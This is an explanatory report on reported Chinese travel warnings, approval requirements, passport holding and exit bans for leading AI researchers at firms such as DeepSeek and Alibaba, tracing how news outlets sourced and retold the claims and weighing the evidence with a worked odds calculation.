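# China's reported travel limits and passport holding for leading AI researchers

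## The researchers, the companies and the forms of travel control

Since early 2025, news organisations have reported that Chinese officials and companies restrict foreign travel by some of the country's leading AI researchers. The first reports were that officials had advised against visiting the United States and that staff at the startup DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. By 2026 the reported controls were more formal. Some founders, researchers and executives at private companies reportedly needed government permission before going abroad, and in some cases so did their spouses and children. Most of this information comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. China also has public rules on who may leave the country, and new ones took effect in September 2026.

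The people concerned work mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Building such systems takes computing hardware, data and know-how, and developers carry the know-how with them when they change jobs or cross a border. Chinese officials fear that travelling experts could disclose confidential information about the country's progress, and that a foreign government could detain an executive as a bargaining chip, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). The second fear has a precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, at the request of the United States.

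### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the R1 model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Asks Staff Not To Leave China, Takes Away Passports*. DeepSeek's parent company is the hedge fund High-Flyer. Hangzhou is the capital of Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group that also develops AI models, has its headquarters in the same province.

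DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200 when the passport reports appeared in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. Even a rule covering everyone at both firms would have applied to only about 330 people, and the reports concern a smaller group, the staff who develop AI models.

DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in written steps before answering. The company claimed that its models matched or beat those of leading American companies such as OpenAI and Google at much lower cost. It lets anyone download and use its models, and Chinese local governments soon began building them into their systems.

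This openness can be reconciled with the restrictions on staff, although The Decoder saw a sharp contrast between them. A published model lets outsiders run the finished product, but it does not give them the experience of the people who trained it or their unpublished work on the next one.

In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a rare meeting with leading figures from the technology sector. Liang began to receive invitations to meet the country's leaders, and officials in Zhejiang started screening potential investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's management. *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025) described the company's new status as akin to that of a national treasure, and the restrictions on how it operates as one result.

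### Five forms of control

The reports and rules describe five forms of travel control, which differ widely although headlines tend to call them all "travel bans" or "travel curbs". They appear here in order of severity, from the form that leaves the traveller the most choice to the one that leaves the least. One person can be subject to several at once.

A travel warning is official advice not to visit a country, and people who ignore it break no rule. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang issued such a warning in early 2025. They told executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary. The advice can still be hard to ignore, since a founder may depend on official goodwill in other matters.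 One founder of a major AI startup reportedly cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Many governments publish their travel warnings, but this one became public only because unnamed people described it to the Wall Street Journal.

Travel reporting requires people to tell an employer or a public authority about a trip, but not to get permission for it. Under the 2025 warning, executives who chose to travel were to report their plans before leaving and, once back, to brief the authorities on what they had done and whom they had met. Reporting in advance still gives officials time to object, and expecting an interview afterwards may change whom a researcher agrees to meet. Timsina mentions no penalty for failing to report. Any record of the trip is kept in official or company files, which outsiders cannot see.

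Travel approval requires a person to obtain permission before each foreign trip, so silence or delay from the authority is enough to keep them at home. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by ThePrint, reports that government agencies began to impose this requirement on some AI specialists in private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Bloomberg did not name a penalty for leaving without permission or explain whether border officers check for it. The consequences probably depend on the requirement's legal basis. Chinese law already requires consent for foreign travel by secret-related personnel, people it treats as having access to state secrets, but it is unclear how many AI researchers fall into that category. The authorities informed the affected people individually, and there is no published list from which to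 count them.

Passport holding means that an employer or an authority keeps a person's passport, and the person has to ask for it back to travel. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reports that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, took the passports of key DeepSeek research and development staff. It is unclear whether High-Flyer acted on its own initiative or on government orders.

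Passport holding is hard to defy, because an employee without a passport cannot ordinarily board an international flight. An employee could refuse to hand the passport over, but the press accounts do not describe what would follow. Passport holding ranks above travel approval here because it removes the means of travel as well as the permission. It may be the less formal of the two legally, because a private employer can hold passports without any official decision. This leaves no public record and may leave the employee with nothing to appeal against.

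An exit ban is a decision by a public authority, enforced at the border, that a named person may not leave the country. An employer can forbid a trip, as DeepSeek's executives reportedly did for some research staff, but it cannot stop anyone at the border. Border officers will likely turn back a person under an exit ban who tries to leave through an official crossing, even if the person has a valid passport.

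The rules behind exit bans are public. The newest are in Order No. 841, a regulation on exit and entry from the State Council, China's central government. Its grounds for a ban include breaking technology export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press story. Individual decisions can be much harder to find out about. The best-known AI case involves two founders of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore before the American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. ThePrint credits the news of their exit bans to the Financial Times, not to an official notice.

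### Older controls in universities, state firms and the nuclear sector

All of these methods were used elsewhere before they were applied to AI companies. Chinese authorities have for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms. State-owned enterprises are known to hold the passports of their senior executives and of Communist Party officials. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that employers have also held the passports of academics and other public-sector employees. For some time before 2026, some private-sector AI engineers also had to report their foreign travel plans to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need approval.

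The older controls mostly depended on a person's employer or rank. State firms and public universities answer to the government, which can manage their senior staff much as it manages officials. This arrangement fits frontier AI poorly because much of China's top AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and private startups. Bloomberg's sources say the authorities now add people to the list based on their importance to the country, not simply their seniority or place of work. If so, a junior engineer at a private startup could face a control once typical of a state company's chairman. Bloomberg could not establish how far down the ranks the new requirement goes.

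### Main events, February 2025 to September 2026

The press reports below are listed by publication date, and the controls may have begun earlier. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, is the source for the extension of the controls to families.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris hosts an international AI summit; Liang Wenfeng has declined an invitation | Asia Business Daily |
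| 28 February 2025 | The Wall Street Journal reports a travel warning and travel reporting for AI leaders | Timsina |
| 14 March 2025 | The Information reports that DeepSeek has forbidden some research staff to travel abroad | Osawa and Liu |
| April 2026 | Chinese officials demand that Meta unwind its purchase of Manus | Nusca |
| By late May 2026 | The Financial Times has reported exit bans on two Manus founders | ThePrint |
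| 26 May 2026 | Bloomberg reports travel approval for some AI specialists at private firms | ThePrint |
| 31 July 2026 | The State Council publishes Order No. 841 | 黃 |
| 15 September 2026 | Order No. 841 takes effect | ABC News |
| 28 September 2026 | Bloomberg reports that some spouses and children also need travel approval | 黃 |

### Why the matter bears on international agreements

Suppose a group of states agreed to develop frontier AI only through a joint project, an international body they would set up and run together. Member states could close down rival projects on their own territory and perhaps keep track of the computing hardware there, but the people who had worked on those projects would still know how to build such systems. The joint project might not hire all of them, and some might not want to join. A non-member state, or a company based in one, could then offer them work.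 Members could respond by paying researchers to stay or to work on something else, asking them to report their travel, requiring approval for it, or forbidding them to leave. China's reported controls are relevant to this choice because they show how one state with a leading AI industry treats skilled people whose departure it fears. The parallel is imperfect, since China is guarding a national advantage against a rival, while members of a joint project would be enforcing a shared restriction. In both cases, though, a government wants to keep know-how from crossing a border, and the people who have it may have good reasons to travel.

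## The 2025 press reports and their sources

Almost all the public information about travel controls on Chinese AI researchers in 2025 comes from two news stories. On 28 February, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were warning AI leaders against visiting the United States. On 14 March, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported on travel restrictions on research staff at DeepSeek. Both stories relied on unnamed sources. Other outlets retold the stories many times, and some changed the details of who had imposed the restrictions, whom they covered and how strict they were.

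### The Wall Street Journal on warnings to AI leaders

The Journal cited people familiar with the matter for its account of the travel warning and the reporting of trips that accompanied it. The warning advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, and executives in sensitive industries to avoid American allies as well.

Summaries of the story differ on how firm the advice was. Timsina wrote in one place that the authorities were "instructing" people and in another that they were discouraging them. Asia Business Daily wrote that officials "recommend" that executives stay away, and noted that there was no outright ban. Nover (2025), in the newsletter GZERO AI, described warnings and added that there was no official travel ban. None of the three mentioned a penalty for going.

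The fear that an executive might be detained may explain why the advice also covered American allies, since Canada arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou. Besides detention and leaks, The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* lists two concerns from the Journal's story: that Chinese technology would pass to American companies through acquisitions or licensing deals, and that skilled people would move abroad.

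Fears of detention and emigration call for different controls. Detention is a risk mainly for well-known executives, and only in countries that might arrest them for the United States, so a warning about those countries is a sensible response. A warning about America does little to stop a researcher who wants to emigrate, because they can leave from any airport. If the authorities worried most about emigration, they would want a control that covers every destination and includes junior staff.

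The Journal reported that Liang Wenfeng did not attend the Paris AI summit and that another founder cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024. Only the cancellation has a stated cause, an instruction from Beijing. Asia Business Daily presents both as results of the official guidance, but Timsina reports Liang's refusal without a reason, and Liang might have stayed at home anyway because his company had become world-famous a few weeks earlier. The 2024 cancellation came before DeepSeek released R1, so officials were apparently stopping individual trips before that model's success made Chinese AI researchers famous.

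The guidance applied to Chinese experts travelling abroad, not to foreigners visiting China. The Decoder noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said participants from around the world were welcome at an AI summit China planned for later that year. Chinese researchers can also reveal secrets at a conference in Shanghai, but there the Chinese authorities can watch who meets whom, and no foreign government can arrest the speaker.

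### The Information on DeepSeek's research staff

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information described two measures, using separate sources for each. Three people familiar with DeepSeek told them that company executives had in the preceding weeks barred some employees who developed AI models from traveling abroad freely. Two other people described the Zhejiang provincial government's screening of investors. Later articles often merged the company's travel limits with the province's screening.

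The word "freely" leaves room for trips that the company agreed to. NDTV similarly wrote that High-Flyer kept passports so that key employees could not leave without approval. If that is right, DeepSeek's staff needed their employer's approval to travel abroad, and the employer enforced this by holding their passports.

According to Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), the purpose was to protect confidential information that "could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". A company has its own commercial reasons to guard trade secrets, but a firm that restricts travel to protect state secrets may be carrying out a legal duty. The quoted phrase covers both, so it doesn't show whether High-Flyer was acting for itself or for the government.

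### How other outlets changed the claims

The Decoder's early summary was among the more careful. The Decoder reported that nobody had confirmed whether DeepSeek's management or the government had imposed the restrictions, and that it was unclear how many people were affected. But its opening sentence referred generally to DeepSeek employees working on AI models, whereas Osawa and Liu had written of "some" of them.

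Other outlets attributed the restrictions to the state instead of the company. ForkLog did so in its headline, *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees*. Jain did the same in the headline *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers*, but attributed the withholding of passports to DeepSeek in the article itself. The table compares some of the later wordings with the original claims.

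| Original claim | Later wording | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives restricted travel; High-Flyer held passports | "The Chinese government has confiscated the passports of employees" | Asia Business Daily |
| High-Flyer held passports | High-Flyer "has been compelled to store employees' documents" | ForkLog |
| Some staff could not travel abroad freely | Several employees "are prohibited from travelling outside of China" | Firstpost |
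| Zhejiang officials screened investors before meetings | The Chinese government has "a direct role in deciding who can invest" | NDTV |
| DeepSeek had a status "akin to national treasure" | President Xi's administration "labelled" it a national treasure | NDTV |
| Officials advised against visiting the United States | The government "issued an order prohibiting" such visits | Firstpost |
| Officials advised against visiting the United States and, for executives, its allies | The advice covered "Western countries, including the United States" | Asia Business Daily |

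Some of these changes are minor. "Western countries" is a loose paraphrase of "the United States and its allies", inaccurate mainly for allies such as Japan and South Korea. The "national treasure" row records a bigger mistake. Osawa and Liu made the comparison themselves, but within days other outlets were reporting it as an official title. The most serious change is in who took the passports, since a government confiscating passports from a private company's staff is quite different from an employer collecting them.

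Several articles contradict themselves about who took the passports or whether the travel limits were an order or advice. Asia Business Daily opens its DeepSeek article by reporting that the Chinese government confiscated passports, but two paragraphs later it reports that High-Flyer did. Firstpost initially writes that the Journal reported an order, then further down that it reported advice.

Retelling also made the evidence look broader than it was. Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, posted about the DeepSeek story on social media. NDTV then wrote that Robison had cited three unnamed sources for the purpose of the travel ban, which reads as though The Verge had found its own sources. dev.ua's *Key engineers of China's DeepSeek AI have had their passports confiscated* makes clear that Robison was citing The Information, so the three sources in both versions are almost certainly the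 same people. The Asia Business Daily article is one step further removed from them, since it credits the American site TechCrunch, which credited The Information.

The same thing happened with Bloomberg's May 2026 story on travel approval. Bloomberg's text, as reprinted by ThePrint, mentions only state-owned enterprises holding passports. Yet The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, citing Bloomberg, reported that researchers at private companies had to surrender their passports to their employers. It also placed the start of the DeepSeek controls "earlier this year", although the reports date from March 2025, and described an affected group growing to several thousand, although Bloomberg had found the scope unclear. The article may rest on other information, but it cites none. Someone searching for confirmation of the 2025 passport story could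 easily mistake this article for it.

Such errors have ordinary causes. The Information charges for its articles, so many readers and some writers depend on free summaries. A headline also has room for only one actor, and "China" is shorter and more dramatic than "executives at a hedge fund's AI subsidiary". The difference between a government order and a company's own decision is central for anyone asking whether states are willing to confine private researchers. Some people would still say the substitution does little harm, because a prominent Chinese company is unlikely to defy the government on a sensitive matter. The Next Web itself wrote that the line between corporate policy and government guidance is blurred in practice. That may be true, but it does not show that the government gave an order in this case.

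### Comments from DeepSeek and Chinese officials

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the 2025 stories. After the Journal's report, Reuters asked the White House and China's State Council Information Office for comment, and neither responded immediately. Jain wrote that DeepSeek had made no public statement about the travel allegations. None of the articles discussed here quotes High-Flyer. When Bloomberg approached DeepSeek, Alibaba and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in May 2026, none replied.

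China's foreign ministry could also have denied the reports at its press briefings. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on March 3, 2025*, the ministry's transcript of its first briefing after the Journal's story, contains four questions from Reuters and one from Bloomberg, on subjects such as tariffs, Ukraine and the deportation of Uyghurs from Thailand. None of these concerns AI researchers. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on March 17, 2025*, the transcript of the first briefing after The Information's story, contains no question about DeepSeek or passports.

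The ministry edits and publishes these transcripts itself, so it could have left out an exchange. If the transcripts are complete, nobody raised the subject, so the spokespeople did not avoid it. A question might not have drawn an informative answer. When Bloomberg asked on 17 March whether President Xi would meet foreign chief executives that month, Mao Ning replied that there was nothing to announce.

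### How to weigh anonymous sources

Anonymous sources are common in reporting on China, where speaking to foreign journalists about a sensitive subject can bring serious trouble. Readers can judge their claims by considering how many sources there are, what they were in a position to know, whether they learned it separately, why they might be talking, and what the outlet stands to lose if they are wrong. This is better than believing every anonymous source, which would mean accepting any rumour, or ignoring them all, which would leave almost nothing to say about this topic.

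Osawa and Liu cited three people for the travel limits and two others for the investor screening. The summaries of the Journal's story do not include the number of its sources. A count is useful only if the sources learned what they know separately. Three people who heard about passport holding from the same employee are closer to one witness than to three, so they are weaker evidence than three employees who each handed over a passport. A reader usually cannot tell which of these the reporters had.

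Osawa and Liu described their three anonymous sources as familiar with "the company", which could include an employee, an investor, a recruiter or a business partner. The Information has used stronger descriptions in other stories about DeepSeek, such as people with "direct knowledge of the plan" in a January 2026 article about the company's next model. News outlets do not use these phrases very precisely, but the weaker one suggests some caution about how close the three people were to the decision.

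The reporters' other work is also evidence of access. Osawa and Liu reported on 19 February 2025 that DeepSeek was considering outside investment for the first time, according to the archive of The Information. They were therefore already talking to people close to the company, and a story about officials screening investors was a natural follow-up. The Information went on to publish a series of exclusives about DeepSeek's chips, models and fundraising, but not all of them were right about timing. In January 2026 it reported that DeepSeek would release its V4 model in the coming weeks, and in early April Liu was still describing the release as a few weeks away. This shows that well-placed sources can be wrong about DeepSeek, although plans do change, and a missed launch date is a different kind of error from an invented passport rule.

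People who talk to reporters usually have a motive, though that does not make them liars. An employee who has lost the use of a passport may want the practice to end. An investor whom officials have kept away from DeepSeek may want to complain about them. Even an official might have had a reason to talk to the Journal, since a newspaper report spreads a warning to many more entrepreneurs than private calls can reach. American politics also gave some outsiders an interest. ForkLog noted that in the same month OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban its models. Stories that showed the Chinese state directing DeepSeek's staff were useful to the company's competitors, which is a reason to check claims about the state's role with particular care.

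Osawa and Liu published the story under their own names, and The Information risks losing subscribers if its reporting on DeepSeek is often wrong, because the investors and executives who pay for it would notice. The Journal has a similar reputation to protect. An error is less likely to be exposed here than in a story about an American firm, because DeepSeek seldom comments and outsiders cannot check whether it is holding passports. Sites that rewrite other outlets' stories risk much less, since they can blame the original for any error. ThePrint, for example, states beneath its copy of the Bloomberg story that it takes no responsibility for the content.

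### A worked example

A calculation shows how much such reports should change a reader's mind. Its numbers are illustrative and do not measure the DeepSeek case. Suppose a reader hears a rumour that a company is holding its researchers' passports and, before seeing any reporting, thinks there is a 30% chance it is true. Suppose a newsroom with its own sources is five times as likely to publish the story if the rumour is true as if it is false.

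If 30 out of 100 rumours of this kind are true, and the newsroom publishes stories about half of the true ones and a tenth of the false ones, it will publish 15 true stories and 7 false ones. Since 68% of the published stories are true, seeing the report should raise a reader's confidence in the rumour from 30% to 68%.

A second newsroom, equally reliable but with different sources, looks into the same rumours. On average it reports half of the 15 true ones and a tenth of the 7 false ones, or 7.5 and 0.7. Among the rumours both newsrooms have reported, 91% are true.

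Statisticians do the same sum with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true

The starting odds are 30/70, or about 0.43. One report multiplies them by five, to 2.14, and a second independent report multiplies them by five again, to 10.7. The last two odds correspond to the same 68% and 91%.

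A website that repeats whatever the first newsroom publishes will repeat the 7 false stories as readily as the 15 true ones, so its copy leaves the odds unchanged and a reader who sees it should stay 68% sure. Someone who mistook the original and five rewrites for six independent reports would end up more than 99.9% sure.

In practice, a second report is often only partly independent of the first. Its reporter may talk to one new person and one whom the first reporter also interviewed. If that makes the second report only twice as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the reader's confidence in the claim should rise from 68% to 81%. The starting belief also matters, since a reader who began at 10% would reach only 36% after the first report.

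The same calculation can include the company's silence. Suppose DeepSeek would say nothing in 95% of cases if the story were true and 80% if it were false, because it rarely answers the press. Its silence would then raise a 68% belief that the story is true to about 72%. Silence would be much stronger evidence if it came from a firm that normally rebuts false stories within hours.

Each claim has to be assessed separately, because an article can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. The Information's story is good evidence that DeepSeek limited travel but weak evidence that the government ordered the limits, since its sources attributed them to company executives.

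### Three claims about the 2025 controls

**Some AI researchers and executives very likely faced limits on foreign travel.** The Journal and The Information reported different measures two weeks apart, and both fit a wider effort to keep AI expertise in China. Later reporting supported each account. In 2026, Bloomberg reported that some private-sector AI engineers had long had to tell the authorities about foreign trips, which matches part of the Journal's account. It also named DeepSeek among the firms whose staff now needed approval. Bloomberg relied on its own sources, though they may overlap with those of the earlier stories. How many people the 2025 limits covered remains unknown.

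**High-Flyer probably held the passports of some DeepSeek staff, but this is less certain.** The claim is concrete and concerns something employees would have experienced themselves, and Chinese state-owned firms already held employees' passports. However, every version traces back to The Information, and the articles that seem to confirm it separately are retellings. Bloomberg's 2026 story supports limits on travel at DeepSeek but does not mention passports there. A report from a second newsroom that had spoken to an affected employee would strengthen the claim more than further summaries would.

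It is unclear whether the state ordered DeepSeek's restrictions. The Journal's sources described officials giving the travel warnings, so state involvement in those is as well supported as the warnings themselves. The evidence that the state ordered the passport holding is circumstantial. At about the same time, Zhejiang officials were screening DeepSeek's investors and officials in the province were advising AI executives against travel, and the reported purpose of holding the passports included protecting state secrets. Government agencies also reportedly imposed a travel approval requirement on some staff in 2026, but that does not show who made the decision at DeepSeek a year earlier.

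High-Flyer had its own reasons to act. DeepSeek had just become one of the most closely watched AI companies, and rivals at home and abroad would have been keen to hire the people who built R1. High-Flyer's managers may also have collected the passports without being asked, because they expected officials to want it. An internal notice or an employee's account of who asked for the passports and why would help to decide between these explanations, but neither has become public.

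## The 2026 press reports on travel approval and families

Earlier reports described official advice and company rules, but in 2026 reports began to describe a requirement for government permission. Bloomberg reported on 26 May that agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private firms to get approval before travelling abroad. On 28 September it reported that some of their spouses and children now needed approval too. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. Most other articles summarise one of the two, though a Chinese-language newspaper also cited its own source, a chip company executive.

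### Approval for founders, researchers and executives

Bloomberg published the first story at 8:12 UTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), and ThePrint reprinted it at length. Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told a mix of startup founders, researchers and executives that the restrictions would apply to them. Bloomberg named none of these people. It gave Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of their employers, so the restrictions could apply to many people at each company or only a few, and to people at other companies.

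The sources described notices, and Bloomberg gave no example of a trip that officials had approved or refused. Someone who has just received a notice does not yet know how strictly officials will apply the rule. Bloomberg also referred only to "relevant authorities", so it is unclear which agency decides. Its reporters asked for comment from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the technology sector, but that does not show that the ministry runs the approvals.

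Officials reportedly chose people by their importance to the country. This takes more work than restricting everyone above a certain grade, because officials have to find out who does the important work inside a private company. Job titles are a poor guide in a young firm, so officials probably need help from the company or from other researchers. The method also leaves people unsure of their own position, because an engineer who is free to travel this year may be restricted after a successful project.

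Bloomberg presented the rule as an apparent escalation. It said the older duty to report trips had existed "for some time" but gave no start date. The sources said the plan was not necessarily connected with the dispute over Meta's purchase of Manus, although preventing technology leaks was a goal in both cases.

Bloomberg also warned that the restrictions could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep staff, and that engineers with global ambitions might leave earlier in their careers. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* suggested that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect. These predictions are reasonable, but neither outlet offered evidence that anyone had left or turned down a job because of the restrictions.

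Reuters reported the story the same day. Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, summarised Bloomberg's main claims and added that Reuters could not immediately verify them. News agencies often include this caveat when they report a competitor's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not confirmed the story itself when it published, and does not suggest that its reporters had found a reason to doubt it. The Reuters report therefore neither strengthens nor weakens the evidence for Bloomberg's claims.

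### Approval for spouses and children

Singapore's The Business Times published the fullest English version of the September story, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said agencies had recently begun telling affected people about wider restrictions. The sources said direct relatives of AI and chip executives whose work officials considered paramount to state security now needed Beijing's approval to go abroad, even for a short trip.

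The table sets out what changed between the two stories.

| | 26 May 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People whom agencies had notified | Startup founders, researchers and executives | Prominent startup founders and heads of strategically important companies |
| Industry | AI | AI and chips |
| Whose trips need approval | The specialists' own | Also those of some executives' spouses and children |
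| What the sources could not say | How senior the people are and which roles officials may add | Whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list |
| Expected growth | Officials were adding people by judged importance | Officials plan to add more people over time |

The detailed account of the family rule mentions only executives. The rule may also cover the relatives of ordinary researchers, as headlines about the families of "AI talent" suggest, but Bloomberg's sources did not say so.

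InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary that quotes long passages of Bloomberg's story, reports that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for family trips. Two sources are respectable support for such a specific claim, although both may have heard it from the same person.

Family restrictions seem to be older than the AI rule. The Taiwanese article *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reported that controls on university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms had sometimes applied to their relatives. The South Korean article *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (Herald Economy, 2026) reported that China already restricted the families of people who work on strategic technology. Both articles draw on Bloomberg, so they probably took this detail from the same source. If it is right, officials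 extended an existing practice to private technology companies.

### Why officials might restrict families

Bloomberg reported that the controls are meant to keep know-how and information from reaching the United States. That purpose explains the restrictions on researchers better than those on their relatives, since most spouses and children know little about how to train an AI model. Some spouses work in the same industry, and a relative could carry documents, but a rule aimed at those risks would not need to cover a child's holiday travel.

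吳 also reported that unnamed observers guessed that officials would justify the rule as protecting the relatives' safety, but that its real purpose was to stop whole families from fleeing. The safety explanation could have some basis, since Chinese officials already feared that a foreign government might detain an executive, and such a government could also put pressure on an executive through a relative.

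The second explanation fits the details better. A researcher who goes to a conference while their spouse and children stay in China has a strong reason to come back. If the family could leave freely, they could take a short holiday during the researcher's business trip, and none of them would have to return. This would explain why even short trips require approval. This is still an inference, because nobody has published an official document or a named official's account of why the rule exists.

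Under this explanation, officials could approve more of the researchers' own trips because control over their families would partly replace control over the researchers themselves. A company could still send its founder abroad to meet customers. Bloomberg's reporting does not show whether officials have used the rule this way.

### A chip executive's account

星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily)'s *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) contains the only separate testimony. An executive at a well-known AI chip company in mainland China told the newspaper that the company's secret-related personnel, including the executive, had faced limits on leaving the mainland for several years. Even a trip to Hong Kong required strict approval. Their spouses and children could so far travel as before, and the children could still apply to study abroad.

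The executive described their own situation, so the account is more direct than one from someone "familiar with the matter", but it comes from one anonymous person at one unnamed company. It supports the general claim that people in China's AI industry need permission to travel, and it suggests that the requirement began well before 2026 in the chip business. Because secret-related personnel are a long-standing legal category, the executive's experience does not show that officials also keep the newer list that Bloomberg described.

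The account is consistent with Bloomberg's story about families. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered everyone's relatives, and it apparently did not cover those at this executive's company, at least by the end of September. The notices might not have arrived yet, or officials might have judged the company less important than others. Bloomberg's sources could also have been wrong, but one company without the rule is weak evidence of that.

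### Errors in the retelling

星島日報 stated in its Chinese headline that the families of secret-related personnel need approval to leave, but the only member of that group in the article told the paper that families were unaffected. The Business Times text of Bloomberg's story does not use the category "secret-related personnel".

The headline of *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, from Slovenia's Monitor, also differs from the article's text. The headline means that the top AI experts may not travel abroad, but the article explains that they must obtain permission. How much this matters depends on how often officials give permission, and nobody has published a figure. If officials approve 95 of every 100 requests, they mainly learn where people are going, whereas approving only 5 would be close to a ban.

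Other retellings described a larger group. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens by applying the requirement to "people working in AI at private firms". Bloomberg had reported it only for people in advanced AI work whom officials considered strategically important, a condition that heise online kept. Without that condition, the rule would apply to many ordinary programmers.

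Some writers also merged the approval list with Order No. 841, the exit and entry regulation that took effect in September. 吳 opened by presenting the family restrictions as widening the new regulation, and 星島日報 described the two as working together. In The Business Times' version of its report, Bloomberg wrote that China was implementing the regulation "separately". The regulation may give officials another way to stop people, but Bloomberg did not report that it was the basis for the approval requirement.

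The most consequential error concerns passports. Bloomberg's May story mentioned them only in connection with state firms, but Noqta (2026), which also covered that story, wrote that some staff had reportedly given up theirs. A reader who saw this and the similar claim in The Next Web could easily think two outlets had confirmed that passports were being held across the private sector.

The Next Web probably combined the 2026 story with the 2025 reports on DeepSeek, since it mistakenly dated the DeepSeek controls to 2026. The reason it gave for collecting passports, access to possible state or commercial secrets, also closely resembles the one outlets gave for DeepSeek's restrictions a year earlier.

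The timing also makes it unlikely that The Next Web did its own reporting. Bloomberg's story appeared at 16:12 Beijing time, and The Next Web said the companies had not commented as of that evening. A reporter with good contacts could have found a new source in those few hours, but would probably have mentioned it. The Next Web also called the passport requirement an informal exit ban, although only a public authority can impose an exit ban.

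### Whether the 2026 reports confirm those of 2025

Bloomberg described a different measure from those of 2025 and may have relied on some of the same sources as the earlier reports. Its reporting therefore supports some of the earlier claims much more than others.

The best-supported claim is that engineers must report their trips, because ThePrint's wording attributes it to Bloomberg's own sources rather than to the Journal. Bloomberg also mentioned the warning against visiting the United States, but credited the Journal, so its report is not additional evidence for the warning.

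Bloomberg's May story makes the earlier reports of travel limits at DeepSeek easier to believe but does not confirm that staff had their passports held. It mentions the Journal's 2025 report and the Financial Times' report on Manus, but not The Information's passport story. Bloomberg would probably have mentioned the passport holding if it had confirmed it, so the omission suggests that it had not. That does not suggest the passport story is false, since news organisations often leave out competitors' claims that they cannot check.

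Bloomberg's May story slightly supports the original account of the 2025 restrictions, in which the company itself restricted the staff. Bloomberg called it unusual for the government to extend travel restrictions to private firms, and reported that agencies had only just begun to do so. The 2026 measure would have been less new if the government had openly confiscated passports at DeepSeek in March 2025, as some outlets wrote. The support is only slight because officials could have given High-Flyer private instructions that Bloomberg never heard about.

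Bloomberg's September story supports its May story less than a report from another newsroom would, because Bloomberg was repeating its own claim and may have spoken to some of the same people. Still, the companies, the ministry or an affected researcher had four months to dispute the claim, and Bloomberg evidently still believed it.

### Silence since September

吳 noted on 1 October 2026 that Chinese officials had not publicly confirmed the details of the family rule, and they still appear not to have done so in early December. No researcher or relative seems to have spoken about the rule under their own name, and no outlet appears to have documented a specific trip that officials refused under it.

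This is weak evidence against the reports. A researcher who complained publicly would risk their career and perhaps their next application to travel. To outsiders, a refused trip also looks much like an ordinary change of plan, because a speaker who drops out of a conference doesn't have to give the real reason.

Companies may eventually reveal more than individuals. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it has to tell investors about important risks to its business. If the restrictions seriously hampered its executives or hiring, a future annual report might mention them. Foreign conference organisers could also compare cancellation rates for invited speakers from the affected companies with those for speakers from other Chinese companies.

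### The number of people affected

There is no reliable figure for how many people need approval. Bloomberg's May story referred to founders, researchers and executives in the plural, which implies at least two of each. In September, two of Bloomberg's sources said "several" specialists had received notices about their families. Taken literally, these statements could describe a group of fewer than ten people or a group of thousands.

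As a hypothetical example, if officials listed 5 people at each of 20 companies, 100 specialists would need approval, and if they listed 50 at each, 1,000 would. If each specialist had a spouse and one child, a family rule that covered everyone on the list would triple those totals to 300 and 3,000. The reports give no reason to prefer either number of specialists, and the family rule may cover only a small part of the list.

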